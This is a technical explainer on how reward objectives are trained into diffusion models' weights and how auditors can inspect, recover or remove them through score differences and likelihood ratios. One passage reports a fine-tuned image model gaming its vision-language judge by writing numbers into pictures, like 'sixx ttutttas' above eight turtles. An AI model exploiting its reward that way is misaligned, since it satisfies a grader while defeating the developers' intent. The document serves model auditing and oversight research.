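# Inspecting, recovering and removing an objective trained into a diffusion model's weights

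## How an objective gets into a diffusion model's weights

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Developers use such models to make images and video, design proteins and plan robot movements. Ordinary training teaches the model to imitate its training data, but developers usually want something narrower, such as a picture that people will like or a path that reaches the goal. They can compute the objective separately at every step of generation and adjust the sample to raise it. Alternatively, they can train the network further until it produces the wanted outputs without that guidance, so they no longer need to compute the objective during generation.

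Further training of this sort leaves an *amortized objective*, whose effect is stored in the weights (the numbers that make up the network) and is no longer computed separately during sampling. An overseer, meaning a developer, auditor or regulator who has to answer for the model later, therefore has no reward file to inspect and no setting that reduces the objective's effect. The overseer may still be able to read the objective from the model, reconstruct it as a function or remove it, and the chance of success at each depends partly on how the objective was trained in.

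### Noise, denoising and the score

Training starts by spoiling data. Take a clean example $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level. As it rises, $a_t$ shrinks and $b_t$ grows until almost nothing of the example remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the sample and the sampler removes a little of it. Typical image models take forty or fifty steps to produce a clean sample.

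Predicting the noise amounts to estimating a quantity called the *score*, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy sample:

$$s(x_t,t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t]\,/\,b_t$$

The score gives every possible noisy sample an arrow pointing in the direction that would make the sample more probable. Many newer image generators use a variant called flow matching and predict a velocity instead of the noise. This difference matters little here because linear formulas convert velocity, noise and score into one another, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. Anyone with two related models can therefore give both the same noisy sample at the same noise level and subtract one score from the other. This *score difference* directly measures how the two models will diverge at that sampling step.

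For images, $x_0$ is a grid of pixel values or a compressed version of one. For robots, it can be a whole plan. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that represents a plan as an array whose columns each hold the robot's state and action at one moment. Diffuser denoises all the columns together. It fixes the first column to the robot's present state, executes the first action of the finished plan, and then plans again. Other systems denoise a single action, given the current state. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers policies of that type.

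### Guidance keeps the objective outside

Suppose a user wants samples that satisfy a condition $c$, say a class label. Bayes' rule splits the score that the user needs into two parts:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid c) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(c\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first part, and in *classifier guidance* a separate classifier supplies the second. Developers must train this classifier on noisy examples because it has to recognise the condition in partly denoised samples. During sampling, the user multiplies the classifier's gradient by a guidance scale $w$ and adds it to the score. At $w=0$ the classifier has no effect, and at $w=1$ the sum estimates the true conditional score. Larger values push samples more strongly toward the condition, usually reducing their variety.

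*Classifier-free guidance* does without the classifier. Developers train one network with the condition as an extra input and replace the condition by a blank in a fraction of the training steps, typically a tenth. The same network then gives a score with the condition and a score without it, and the sampler extrapolates from one toward the other:

$$s_w(x_t,t,c) = s(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl[s(x_t,t,c) - s(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

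This objective is only partly external to the weights. The weights produce both scores, but the sampling code does the extrapolation and sets $w$, so anyone running the model can change either.

Neither formula fully specifies the samples the model produces. Lai and colleagues show that, even with perfect scores and perfect numerical integration, guidance does not in general sample from the model's distribution reweighted in favour of the condition, which is the natural way to read it. An overseer who can read the guidance term exactly therefore still has to look at the samples to know what the model produces.

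Diffuser applies classifier guidance with a reward in the classifier's place. Janner and colleagues trained the trajectory model on recorded behaviour, and trained a second network, $\mathcal{J}$, to predict the total reward of a trajectory from a noisy version of it. At each denoising step the trajectory model proposes a mean $\mu$ for the next, cleaner trajectory, with covariance $\Sigma$, and the planner shifts the proposal uphill on $\mathcal{J}$ before drawing the sample:

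$$\tau^{\,i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu + w\,\Sigma\,\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu),\ \Sigma\bigr)$$

The trajectory model does not model reward, as *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) states, so one model can serve many tasks. In a block-stacking test, Janner and colleagues used a single trained Diffuser model and changed only the function that steered it. On a scale where 100 is perfect execution, Diffuser scored 45.6 when it had to stack blocks in a given order and 58.9 when it had to rearrange them to match a reference. Two established reinforcement learning methods, trained to take the goal as an input, scored zero on both tasks.

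This design is very convenient for oversight because someone can feed trajectories to $\mathcal{J}$ and read its outputs, replace it with another function, or switch it off by setting $w$ to zero. But even a reward-free trajectory model imitates the behaviour in its training data, and it still does so when $\mathcal{J}$ is off. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, guided planning scored 88.9 with data that included expert runs and 42.8 with data from a middling controller. The reward predictor learned from the same data, so the gap is not all due to the trajectory model.

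### Reward fine-tuning moves it inside

Guidance adds computation every time the model runs. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) steered an image model with the gradients of a network that predicts aesthetic ratings, and a single image took almost two minutes on an A100 processor. A model fine-tuned for the same rating took four seconds. It also scored higher, at 6.63 against 6.14 for guidance and 5.95 for the base model, although the comparison used only 50 images for the single prompt "wolf".

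Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The situation at each step consists of the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy sample. The decision is the next, slightly cleaner sample. The reward $r$ arrives once, for the finished image, and is zero at every earlier step. Dividing the process up like this solves a technical problem. Nobody can compute exactly how probable a finished image is under a diffusion model, but each single step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its probability is easy to compute. The gradient that improves the expected reward is then

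$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the expected reward. In practice the trainer generates a batch of images, computes their rewards, adjusts the weights so that the steps leading to high-reward images become more probable, and generates a new batch with the updated model.

The reward can be any program that returns a number. Black and colleagues used the image's JPEG file size, which no prompt can specify because captions hardly ever mention it. When they trained the model to make files small, it dropped backgrounds and smoothed what was left. The finished network makes plainer pictures but has no output that gives their file size.

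Other procedures differ mainly in how they estimate the correction that the reward should produce. Direct reward backpropagation, used by DRaFT and ReFL, differentiates the reward with respect to the image and carries the gradient back through the denoising computation into the weights, so it needs a differentiable reward. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds randomness to a flow matching model's otherwise deterministic sampling, generates a group of images for each prompt, and rewards each image according to how far it lies above or below the group's average. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that all of these amount to training the network's score toward the base model's score plus a correction derived from the reward, which is a good reason to treat them as one family when asking what they leave in the weights.

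Flow-GRPO normalises rewards within each group by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, or doubling them all, doesn't change the training signal, so the offset and scale of those rewards cannot be reconstructed from the weights. DDPO normalises rewards prompt by prompt in a similar way.

Most of these methods also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The usual objective is

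$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[r(x_0) - \alpha\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the KL coefficient $\alpha$ (written $\beta$ by Liu and colleagues) sets the strength of the penalty on it. Because each step is Gaussian, the divergence reduces to the squared difference between the two models' predictions, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the sampler's settings. When the predictions are converted into scores, the penalty applies to the squared difference between the scores.

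Leaving the penalty out changes what ends up in the weights. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to place the right objects in the right number and position. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it, compared with 4.01 with it. When the reward was a model of human preference, image quality held steady without the penalty, but different random starting points gave nearly the same picture. Black and colleagues used no penalty in DDPO and picked by hand the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

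Besides reward fine-tuning, developers can train an objective into the weights through distillation or preference data. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes using a guided sampler as a teacher and training the network to imitate it. When the teacher uses classifier-free guidance, this is called guidance distillation, and what happens to the scale $w$ is a separate question. Diffusion-DPO trains on pairs of images in which people preferred one image to the other. It doesn't fit a separate reward model, so there may be no original reward function to hand over. A model can also have one objective in its weights while another is applied from outside. DDPO, for example, used classifier-free guidance at a fixed scale of 5 during both training and sampling.

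### Adapters, and working backwards from behaviour

Fine-tuning can train all of a model's weights or only a small set of added ones. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it: $W' = W + BA$, up to a constant factor on $BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, an adapter of rank 32, which Liu and colleagues used, has 64,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Black and colleagues mostly trained the whole denoising network, and used LoRA only for a comparison with another method.

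A developer can store the adapter in its own file, or merge it by doing the addition and saving only $W'$. A separate adapter resembles Diffuser's reward model, $\mathcal{J}$, in that the user can leave it out. But unlike $\mathcal{J}$, which takes a trajectory and returns a number, an adapter only alters the computations of the network around it, and its file contains only two matrices per layer.

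*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the inference of a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. Much of that work alternates between guessing a reward and training a policy on the guess, which usually requires the agent's environment or a simulator. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2023) worked without either. They took a base model and an expert model and trained a third network so that its gradient matched the difference between the two models' scores. The result, which they call a *relative reward*, can steer the base model in the way that $\mathcal{J}$ steers Diffuser. An overseer who has the diffusion model is therefore better placed than someone who can only observe behaviour, because the overseer can compute the score at any noisy sample.

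### Three tests and the access they need

*Inspecting* succeeds if the overseer can name the objective or predict its effects on inputs not yet tried. A name alone can mislead, as can a training log, because either may describe what the developers intended rather than what the model learned. Black and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts asking for a given number of animals and used a vision-language model to judge whether the images matched. The image model learned to write the number in the picture, with text like "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. An auditor who reported that the model had been trained to show the right number of animals would have been correct about the developers' intention but wrong about the pictures.

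*Recovering* an objective requires more. It means producing a function that either ranks outputs as the original objective would, or trains another policy to behave as the original would have trained it. The function can't reasonably be expected to match the original's exact values, because normalising rewards discards so much information. Training is harder than ranking, because a function that ranks ordinary samples well may still have errors that an optimiser will find, as happened with the turtles.

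*Removing* an objective means restoring the base model's behaviour on whatever the objective affected while keeping the model's other abilities. Both need to be measured, and the first measurement has to cover more than the training prompts because the effect can spread beyond them. Black and colleagues trained for aesthetic quality on prompts about 45 common animals, and the effect spread to other animals and, more weakly, to household objects. Anyone who has the base model can remove the objective completely by going back to it. Whether that counts as success depends on what else the developers trained in after the base model, because going back removes that too.

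What an overseer can attempt under each test depends on what they hold.

| Access | Inspecting | Recovering | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Study samples for chosen prompts or states | Infer a reward from behaviour | Filter outputs; the model stays as it is |
| Fine-tuned weights | Also query the score and examine the network | Use the score, with no base model to compare it with | Train further |
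| Fine-tuned and base weights | Compare scores and weights | Fit a relative reward to the score difference | Also subtract or shrink the weight difference, or go back to the base model |
| Base weights and a separate adapter file | Same comparisons, with the change already isolated | Same | Also leave the adapter out or scale it down |

Someone who has both the merged model and the adapter file can recover the base weights $W$, apart from rounding error, by subtracting $BA$ from the merged weights $W + BA$. The merged model alone is not enough, because $W$ and $BA$ cannot be separated given only their sum.

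## What an ideally fine-tuned model stores

If a network can represent any distribution and fine-tuning with a KL penalty finds the best one, an overseer who knows the KL coefficient $\alpha$ can recover the reward used in training, up to one constant per prompt. The overseer does this by comparing the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base model give to the same output, without having to locate the reward inside the network. Real models only approximate this ideal, but most attempts to read or rebuild an objective start from it.

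### From reward to probabilities and back

Fix a prompt and consider only finished samples $x_0$. The trainer wants the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x_0)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

To find it, write down a candidate:

$$p^*(x_0) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\,\exp\bigl(r(x_0)/\alpha\bigr), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\bigl[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\bigr]$$

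The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Now write out the KL divergence and collect everything under one logarithm. The objective becomes

$$\alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum.

This formula is the *exponential tilt*. Fine-tuning multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one extra point of reward makes an output about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, about 22,000 times. An output the base model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

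Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward back:

$$r(x_0) = \alpha\log\frac{p^*(x_0)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_0)} + \alpha\log Z$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Lai and colleagues call the first term on the right the implicit reward, and point out that the constant $\alpha\log Z$ depends on the prompt and cancels when comparing two outputs for the same prompt. An overseer can therefore work out how much higher the trainer's reward was for one picture of a cat than for another from the same prompt. To compare a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog made for a different prompt, the overseer would also need to estimate the two constants.

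The formula also recovers anything else that training rewarded. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends it to training that adds a penalty for losing variety or drifting from the base model's overall statistics. The penalty enters the exponent as an additional reward would, so the likelihood ratio yields the sum of the original reward and the penalty term.

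### The same relation at every noise level

A diffusion model works mostly on noisy samples, so the next step is to find out what the tilt does to them. Take the ideal model's outputs and add noise in the usual way, $x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\varepsilon$. Averaging over all the clean samples that could lie behind a given $x_t$ yields

$$p^*_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base},t}(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\bigl[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,\big|\,x_t\bigr]$$

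The expectation covers everything that the base model might turn $x_t$ into. Its logarithm, multiplied by $\alpha$, is the value function:

$$V_t(x_t) = \alpha\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\bigl[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,\big|\,x_t\bigr]$$

The noisy distributions therefore obey the same tilt as the clean ones, with $V_t$ in place of $r$. Take the logarithm and then the gradient. The constant $Z$ drops out, leaving

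$$s^*(x_t,t) - s_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla_{x_t} V_t(x_t)$$

The left side is the score difference, and Lee and colleagues call the right side the optimal *value guidance*. At zero noise, nothing remains to denoise, so $V_0$ equals $r$ and the score difference is the reward's gradient divided by $\alpha$. At higher noise levels, it is the gradient of a forecast of the reward, also divided by $\alpha$.

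The forecast gives extra weight to good outcomes. Suppose the base model, continuing from some noisy sample, reaches a picture with reward 1 in 10% of cases and one with reward 0 otherwise. A network trained by ordinary regression to predict the reward, like Diffuser's $\mathcal{J}$, would learn 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value function is 0.25. The ideal fine-tuned model reaches the good picture in 45% of cases from there, so its expected reward is 0.45, and subtracting the KL penalty for the change gives 0.25.

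Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, reach the same relation by starting from the two models. They define a reward at each noise level as $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the models' noisy distributions, so its gradient is $\alpha$ times the score difference. Like external guidance, this relation adds a correction to a base score. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, build an external guidance term from such a difference. They estimate the score of the reward-weighted distribution separately, subtract the original score, and add the difference during sampling at a strength they choose.

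One step is still missing, because most trainers penalise each denoising step instead of the distribution of finished samples. As Passaro and colleagues note, the step penalties add up to the divergence between whole denoising paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between finished samples. At the optimum of this stricter objective, each step follows

$$p^*(x_{i-1}\mid x_i) = p_{\text{base}}(x_{i-1}\mid x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_{i-1}(x_{i-1}) - V_i(x_i)}{\alpha}\right)$$

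Multiplying these factors along a path from the starting noise $x_T$ to the finished sample $x_0$ cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\exp\bigl((r(x_0) - V_T(x_T))/\alpha\bigr)$. If the starting noise is independent of the finished sample, $V_T$ equals $\alpha\log Z$ for every start, so the finished samples follow the same tilted distribution as before. This condition, called memorylessness, holds for samplers that add enough fresh noise along the way, but not for deterministic samplers, because their starting noise determines the finished sample.

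### A linear reward on a bell curve

The whole calculation fits on one line if the samples are single numbers. Let the base model produce numbers from the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, let the reward be $r(x) = x$, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. The tilt multiplies $\exp(-x^2/2)$ by $\exp(2x)$, and completing the square gives

$$p^*(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2} + 2x\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-2)^2}{2}\right)$$

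The fine-tuned model is $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The reward has no maximum, so only the penalty keeps the mean at 2. Halving the penalty weight $\alpha$ would move the mean to 4.

The log-likelihood ratio is $2x - 2$. Multiplying it by $\alpha$ gives $x - 1$, which is the reward minus the constant $\alpha\log Z = 1$. For the samples 2 and 0, the results are 1 and −1. Each is 1 less than the original reward, but the difference between them is still 2.

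Suppose we add Gaussian noise of variance $v$ without shrinking the sample. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) describes this noising scheme, among others. The means stay at 0 and 2, and both variances grow to $1+v$. The scores are $-x/(1+v)$ for the base model and $-(x-2)/(1+v)$ for the fine-tuned one, so the score difference is $2/(1+v)$ at every $x$.

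| Noise variance $v$ | Score difference | Score difference × α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At zero noise, multiplying by $\alpha$ gives 1, the true slope of the reward. At variance 3 it gives 0.25, which is the correct slope of the value function, but an overseer who took it for the reward's slope would underestimate that slope by a factor of four. Given a noisy sample $x_t$ at that level, the clean sample has mean $x_t/4$ and variance $3/4$ under the base model, so the value function is $V = x_t/4 + 3/4$. Raising the noisy sample by one unit raises the expected clean sample, and hence the expected reward, by only a quarter of a unit.

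The value function's gradient can also be larger than the reward's when the base distribution is less simple. Jin and colleagues trained a flow matching model on a distribution with two humps, 70% of it around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5, and fine-tuned it for the reward $0.1x$ with a KL coefficient of 0.3. Under the tilt, the humps should hardly move, but the right-hand one should grow to about 70%. The model's samples closely followed the predicted curves, including when the researchers strengthened or weakened the correction at sampling time.

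The ideal score difference for this case is $1/3$ everywhere at zero noise. With added noise of variance 1, it falls to about 0.07 at the centre of the left hump and rises to about 1.2 halfway between the humps, where a small push can change which hump the sample ends up in. Much of what fine-tuning changed in this case is therefore easier to find in noisy samples than in clean ones.

### Fine-tuning as regression toward a guided score

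The tilt describes where training should end, and the question is whether actual methods aim there. The form that Lee and colleagues found many of them to share, a base score plus a correction derived from the reward, corresponds to this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[C_1(t)\Bigl(\bigl\|s_\theta - (s_{\text{base}} + \Psi)\bigr\|^2 + C_2(t)\,\bigl\|s_\theta - s_{\text{old}}\bigr\|^2\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\Psi$ is an estimate of the value guidance $\nabla V_t/\alpha$, and $s_{\text{old}}$ is the score of the model before the current update. The term with $s_{\text{old}}$ only keeps each update small. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how much each noise level counts.

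No method can compute the true guidance for a large model, because that would mean averaging over every way of finishing the sample. The methods differ mostly in how they estimate it.

DDPO and the GRPO family run the sampler to the end, and multiply the finished image's reward by the random noise $\varepsilon$ that the sampler added at the step in question:

$$\hat\Psi = \frac{\sigma}{\alpha\,\Omega}\;r(x_0)\,\varepsilon$$

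Here $\sigma$ is the size of the step's noise, and $\Omega$ is how far one unit of score moves the step's mean. Noise that happened to push toward better images gets more weight, so the average over many runs points in the right direction. A single estimate is very noisy, especially in the last steps, where little noise remains in the sample. Methods that clip the ratio between new and old step probabilities, including DDPO and Flow-GRPO, match the common loss only approximately. The approximation is close because implementations clip tightly, at about one part in ten thousand.

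ReFL uses a single step to predict the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy sample. It then uses the reward's gradient at that prediction. Early in sampling the average is blurry, and its reward differs from the average reward of the individual images. The estimate therefore has a large bias at high noise, though little random error. DRaFT avoids this bias by backpropagating the finished image's reward through all remaining steps. This takes so much memory that developers usually backpropagate through only the last few steps, so the earlier ones receive no reward guidance.

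Adjoint Matching carries the gradient back along the denoising path by solving a second equation. Lee and colleagues show that the method reaches the tilted distribution only with a memoryless noise schedule. With any other schedule, an extra factor multiplies the guidance.

To measure these errors, Lee and colleagues built a two-dimensional problem in which they could calculate the true guidance. Methods that guessed the clean sample after one denoising step were badly biased at high noise. The reward-times-noise estimate was unbiased but needed many more samples. With few samples, a biased estimate with a short lookahead could be closer to the true guidance.

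This bias affects what the model learns. Several gradient-based methods give the noisiest steps little weight, which hides their bias when the reward concerns only appearance. When Lee and colleagues used such methods with a preference model as the reward and prompts that also demanded the right content, performance dropped sharply. It improved much faster once they took gradients from finished images and gave the early, noisiest steps more weight. An overseer looking for an objective about content should therefore examine high noise levels too, and expect the signal there to depend on the training method.

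Many methods also multiply the guidance by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that varies with the noise level. The network then learns a score difference of $\gamma(t)\,\nabla V_t/\alpha$, so someone who doesn't know $\gamma(t)$ will misjudge the objective's relative strength at different noise levels.

Most implementations also depart from the formula by using the plain reward of the finished sample and adding the KL penalty for the current step alone, which ignores how this step changes later penalties. In the example with the one-in-ten picture, they would use 0.45 where the formula has 0.25. The two quantities can have the same gradient, as they do for the linear reward on the bell curve, but Lee and colleagues say that they are not identical in general. With no penalty, as in the original DDPO, $\alpha$ is zero and the target score no longer exists. The common form still describes each update, but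 there is no optimum from which to recover the reward.

Diffusion-DPO falls outside this framework because it learns from stored preference pairs instead of its own samples, but it still relies on the tilt. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) explains how Diffusion-DPO replaces the reward with the log-likelihood ratio and trains the model until preferred images have higher ratios than rejected ones. This requires an estimate of the ratio, which an overseer also needs.

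### Computing the likelihood ratio

Song and colleagues found a way to calculate the probability of a finished image. Every diffusion model has a deterministic counterpart, the *probability-flow equation* $dx/dt = f(x,t)$, which passes through the same distribution at each noise level as the random process. Run a clean sample forward through it until it becomes noise, keep track of how much the flow expands or compresses the space around it, and look up the endpoint in the known Gaussian:

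$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot f(x_t,t)\,dt$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot f$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix of derivatives. For an image with 10,000 values, computing it exactly takes about 10,000 derivative passes per time step. Multiplying the matrix by a random vector on both sides takes a single pass and gives the right answer on average, though each estimate has random error.

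The overseer has to do this for both models and subtract, and two long integrals with separate errors can swamp a small difference. Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, instead follow the ratio directly along one path. With $u$ for the velocity of the fine-tuned model, $u'$ for that of the base model and time running from noise to data, a sample moving with $u$ satisfies

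$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_t}{p'_t} = \nabla\!\cdot(u'-u) + (u'-u)\cdot\nabla\log p'_t$$

The ratio starts at one because both models begin from the same noise, and it changes only where their velocities differ. Antipov and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems with known ratios and on gene activity in single cells, comparing one model under two conditions. The equation also applies to two separate models, though large image generators would be much harder.

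*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that one score network defines two probability models, one for random and one for deterministic sampling, which agree if the score is perfect. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) adds that only the deterministic model allows exact likelihood evaluation, and that with an imperfect score, a low training loss doesn't guarantee that this model is close to the data. So even an error-free calculation may give an overseer the likelihood of an image under a sampler that isn't used to generate images.

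**Step probabilities along a path.** With a random sampler, the overseer can use the same Gaussian step probabilities that DDPO relies on in training. If $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the means that the two models propose for step $i$, the log-ratio for a whole path is

$$\sum_i \frac{\|x_{i-1}-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2 - \|x_{i-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

Computing the sum takes one evaluation of each network per step and no derivatives. For an ideal model, the sum equals $(r(x_0) - V_T(x_T))/\alpha$ by the cancellation shown earlier, so it is the same for every path from the same starting noise to the same image. In a real model, it varies from path to path. *RFG* (2025) uses the same decomposition for diffusion models that generate text, where the steps fill in masked words and the probabilities are exact.

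The overseer needs the complete path, so they must either generate the image themselves or construct a path by adding noise to it. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, also point out that the method fails for deterministic samplers because their steps have zero variance.

**Differences in denoising loss.** Diffusion-DPO's estimate works for any finished image, whatever its origin. Add known noise $\varepsilon$ to the image, let both models predict the noise, and compare their errors:

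$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_0)} \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\Bigl[\omega(t)\bigl(\|\varepsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\|^2 - \|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\|^2\bigr)\Bigr]$$

If the fine-tuned model denoises an image better than the base model does, training has probably made that image more likely. One draw of noise gives little evidence, so the overseer has to average the comparison over many draws and noise levels.

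The approximation comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the same bound that justifies ordinary diffusion training. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) shows that the estimated ratio equals the true ratio times a correction for how far each model's bound lies below its log-likelihood. If fine-tuning changes this gap, the estimated ratio changes even where the likelihood hasn't. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) also does not treat such estimates as exact likelihoods of finished samples.

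The weights $\omega(t)$ also matter. Theory prescribes them, but Wang and colleagues note that developers often use a constant. In the bell-curve example, where both scores are exact, the prescribed weights make noise variance $v$ contribute $2(x-1)/(1+v)^2$, and these contributions add up to exactly $2x-2$ over all noise levels. Constant weights would give a different multiple of $x-1$, so the ranking would be the same but the scale would be wrong. Constant weights can also change the ranking when the reward favours one image at high noise and another at low noise.

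Loss differences have proved useful in training. Choi and colleagues used likelihood estimates of this type to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and raised its score for composing objects correctly from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. This was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, which uses step probabilities. The result is good evidence that the estimates push training in the right direction, but training can tolerate errors in scale that would mislead someone trying to reconstruct the reward.

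Reading the **score difference itself** takes by far the least computation. It requires no path or integral, and it introduces no error beyond those of the two networks. The result is a direction rather than a number, so comparing two samples requires summing the score difference along a line between them. In the bell-curve example at zero noise, summing from 0 to 2 gives $0.5 \times 2 \times 2 = 2$, the correct difference in reward. At noise variance 3, the same sum gives 0.5, which is the difference in value.

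Near zero noise, the overseer's reading concerns the reward itself, but the networks are hardest to use there. Converting a noise prediction into a score requires dividing by $b_t$. At $b_t = 0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the difference between two noise predictions becomes an error of 1 in the score difference, half of the true value in the example. Antipov and colleagues found the same instability when converting velocities, and trained a separate network to estimate the score close to the data. At moderate noise, the division amplifies errors less, so the overseer gets a more reliable reading of the value function.

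## Why a correct reading can still be ambiguous or wrong

Even if both networks were perfect and an overseer read the score difference without error, the overseer might still not know which reward the developers used, because different rewards can produce exactly the same weights. Real networks also introduce errors. Much real training ends at a distribution other than the exponential tilt, so the formula that converts a likelihood ratio into a reward does not return the reward used in training.

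### Constants and scale

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its gradient, so the score difference doesn't determine the constant. Nuti and colleagues show that, with exact scores, the relative reward is unique up to this constant. They define it separately at each noise level, by summing the score difference outward from an arbitrary reference point, so the constant can differ between levels. An overseer can therefore compare the rewards of two samples at the same noise level, but not those of a clean sample and a noisy one.

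The reward's scale is also undetermined. The tilt contains the reward only as $r/\alpha$, so training with $2r$ and $2\alpha$ has the same optimum as training with $r$ and $\alpha$. Jin and colleagues show the same ambiguity in sampling. For an ideal model, multiplying the score difference by $w$ has the same effect as having trained with $\alpha/w$, or with a reward $w$ times as large.

An overseer who doesn't know $\alpha$ can still rank the outputs for a prompt and tell that one gap in reward is twice another. But a large likelihood ratio might come from a strong reward or a weak penalty, and the overseer can tell which only from the training configuration.

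### An unknown offset in every state

A robot policy chooses an action $a$ in a state $s$, reaches a new state $s'$, and chooses again. Training therefore teaches it to prefer actions with a high $Q$, which adds what the robot can expect later to the immediate reward:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $V(s')$ is the value of carrying on from the new state. The ideal policy is again a tilt of the base policy:

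$$\pi(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the action removes $V(s)$, which doesn't depend on the action. The overseer can therefore learn from the score difference how $Q$ changes from one action to another, but not how good the state is.

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes EnergyFlow, a robot policy whose network outputs a single number, the energy, and whose score is minus the energy's gradient. The analysis assumes an expert who picks actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, with no base policy. If the network learns the expert's score exactly, its energy equals $-Q/\alpha$ plus an unknown offset $c(s)$. All actions in one state share the offset, so the energy ranks them correctly. Offsets can differ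 between states by an unknown amount, so comparing energies from two states doesn't show which state-action pair is better.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for policies trained relative to a reference policy. If the reference policy's score is subtracted from the trained policy's score, a function fitted perfectly to the difference equals $Q$ up to an offset that can differ between states. Without the subtraction, behavior inherited from the reference policy would look like part of the objective.

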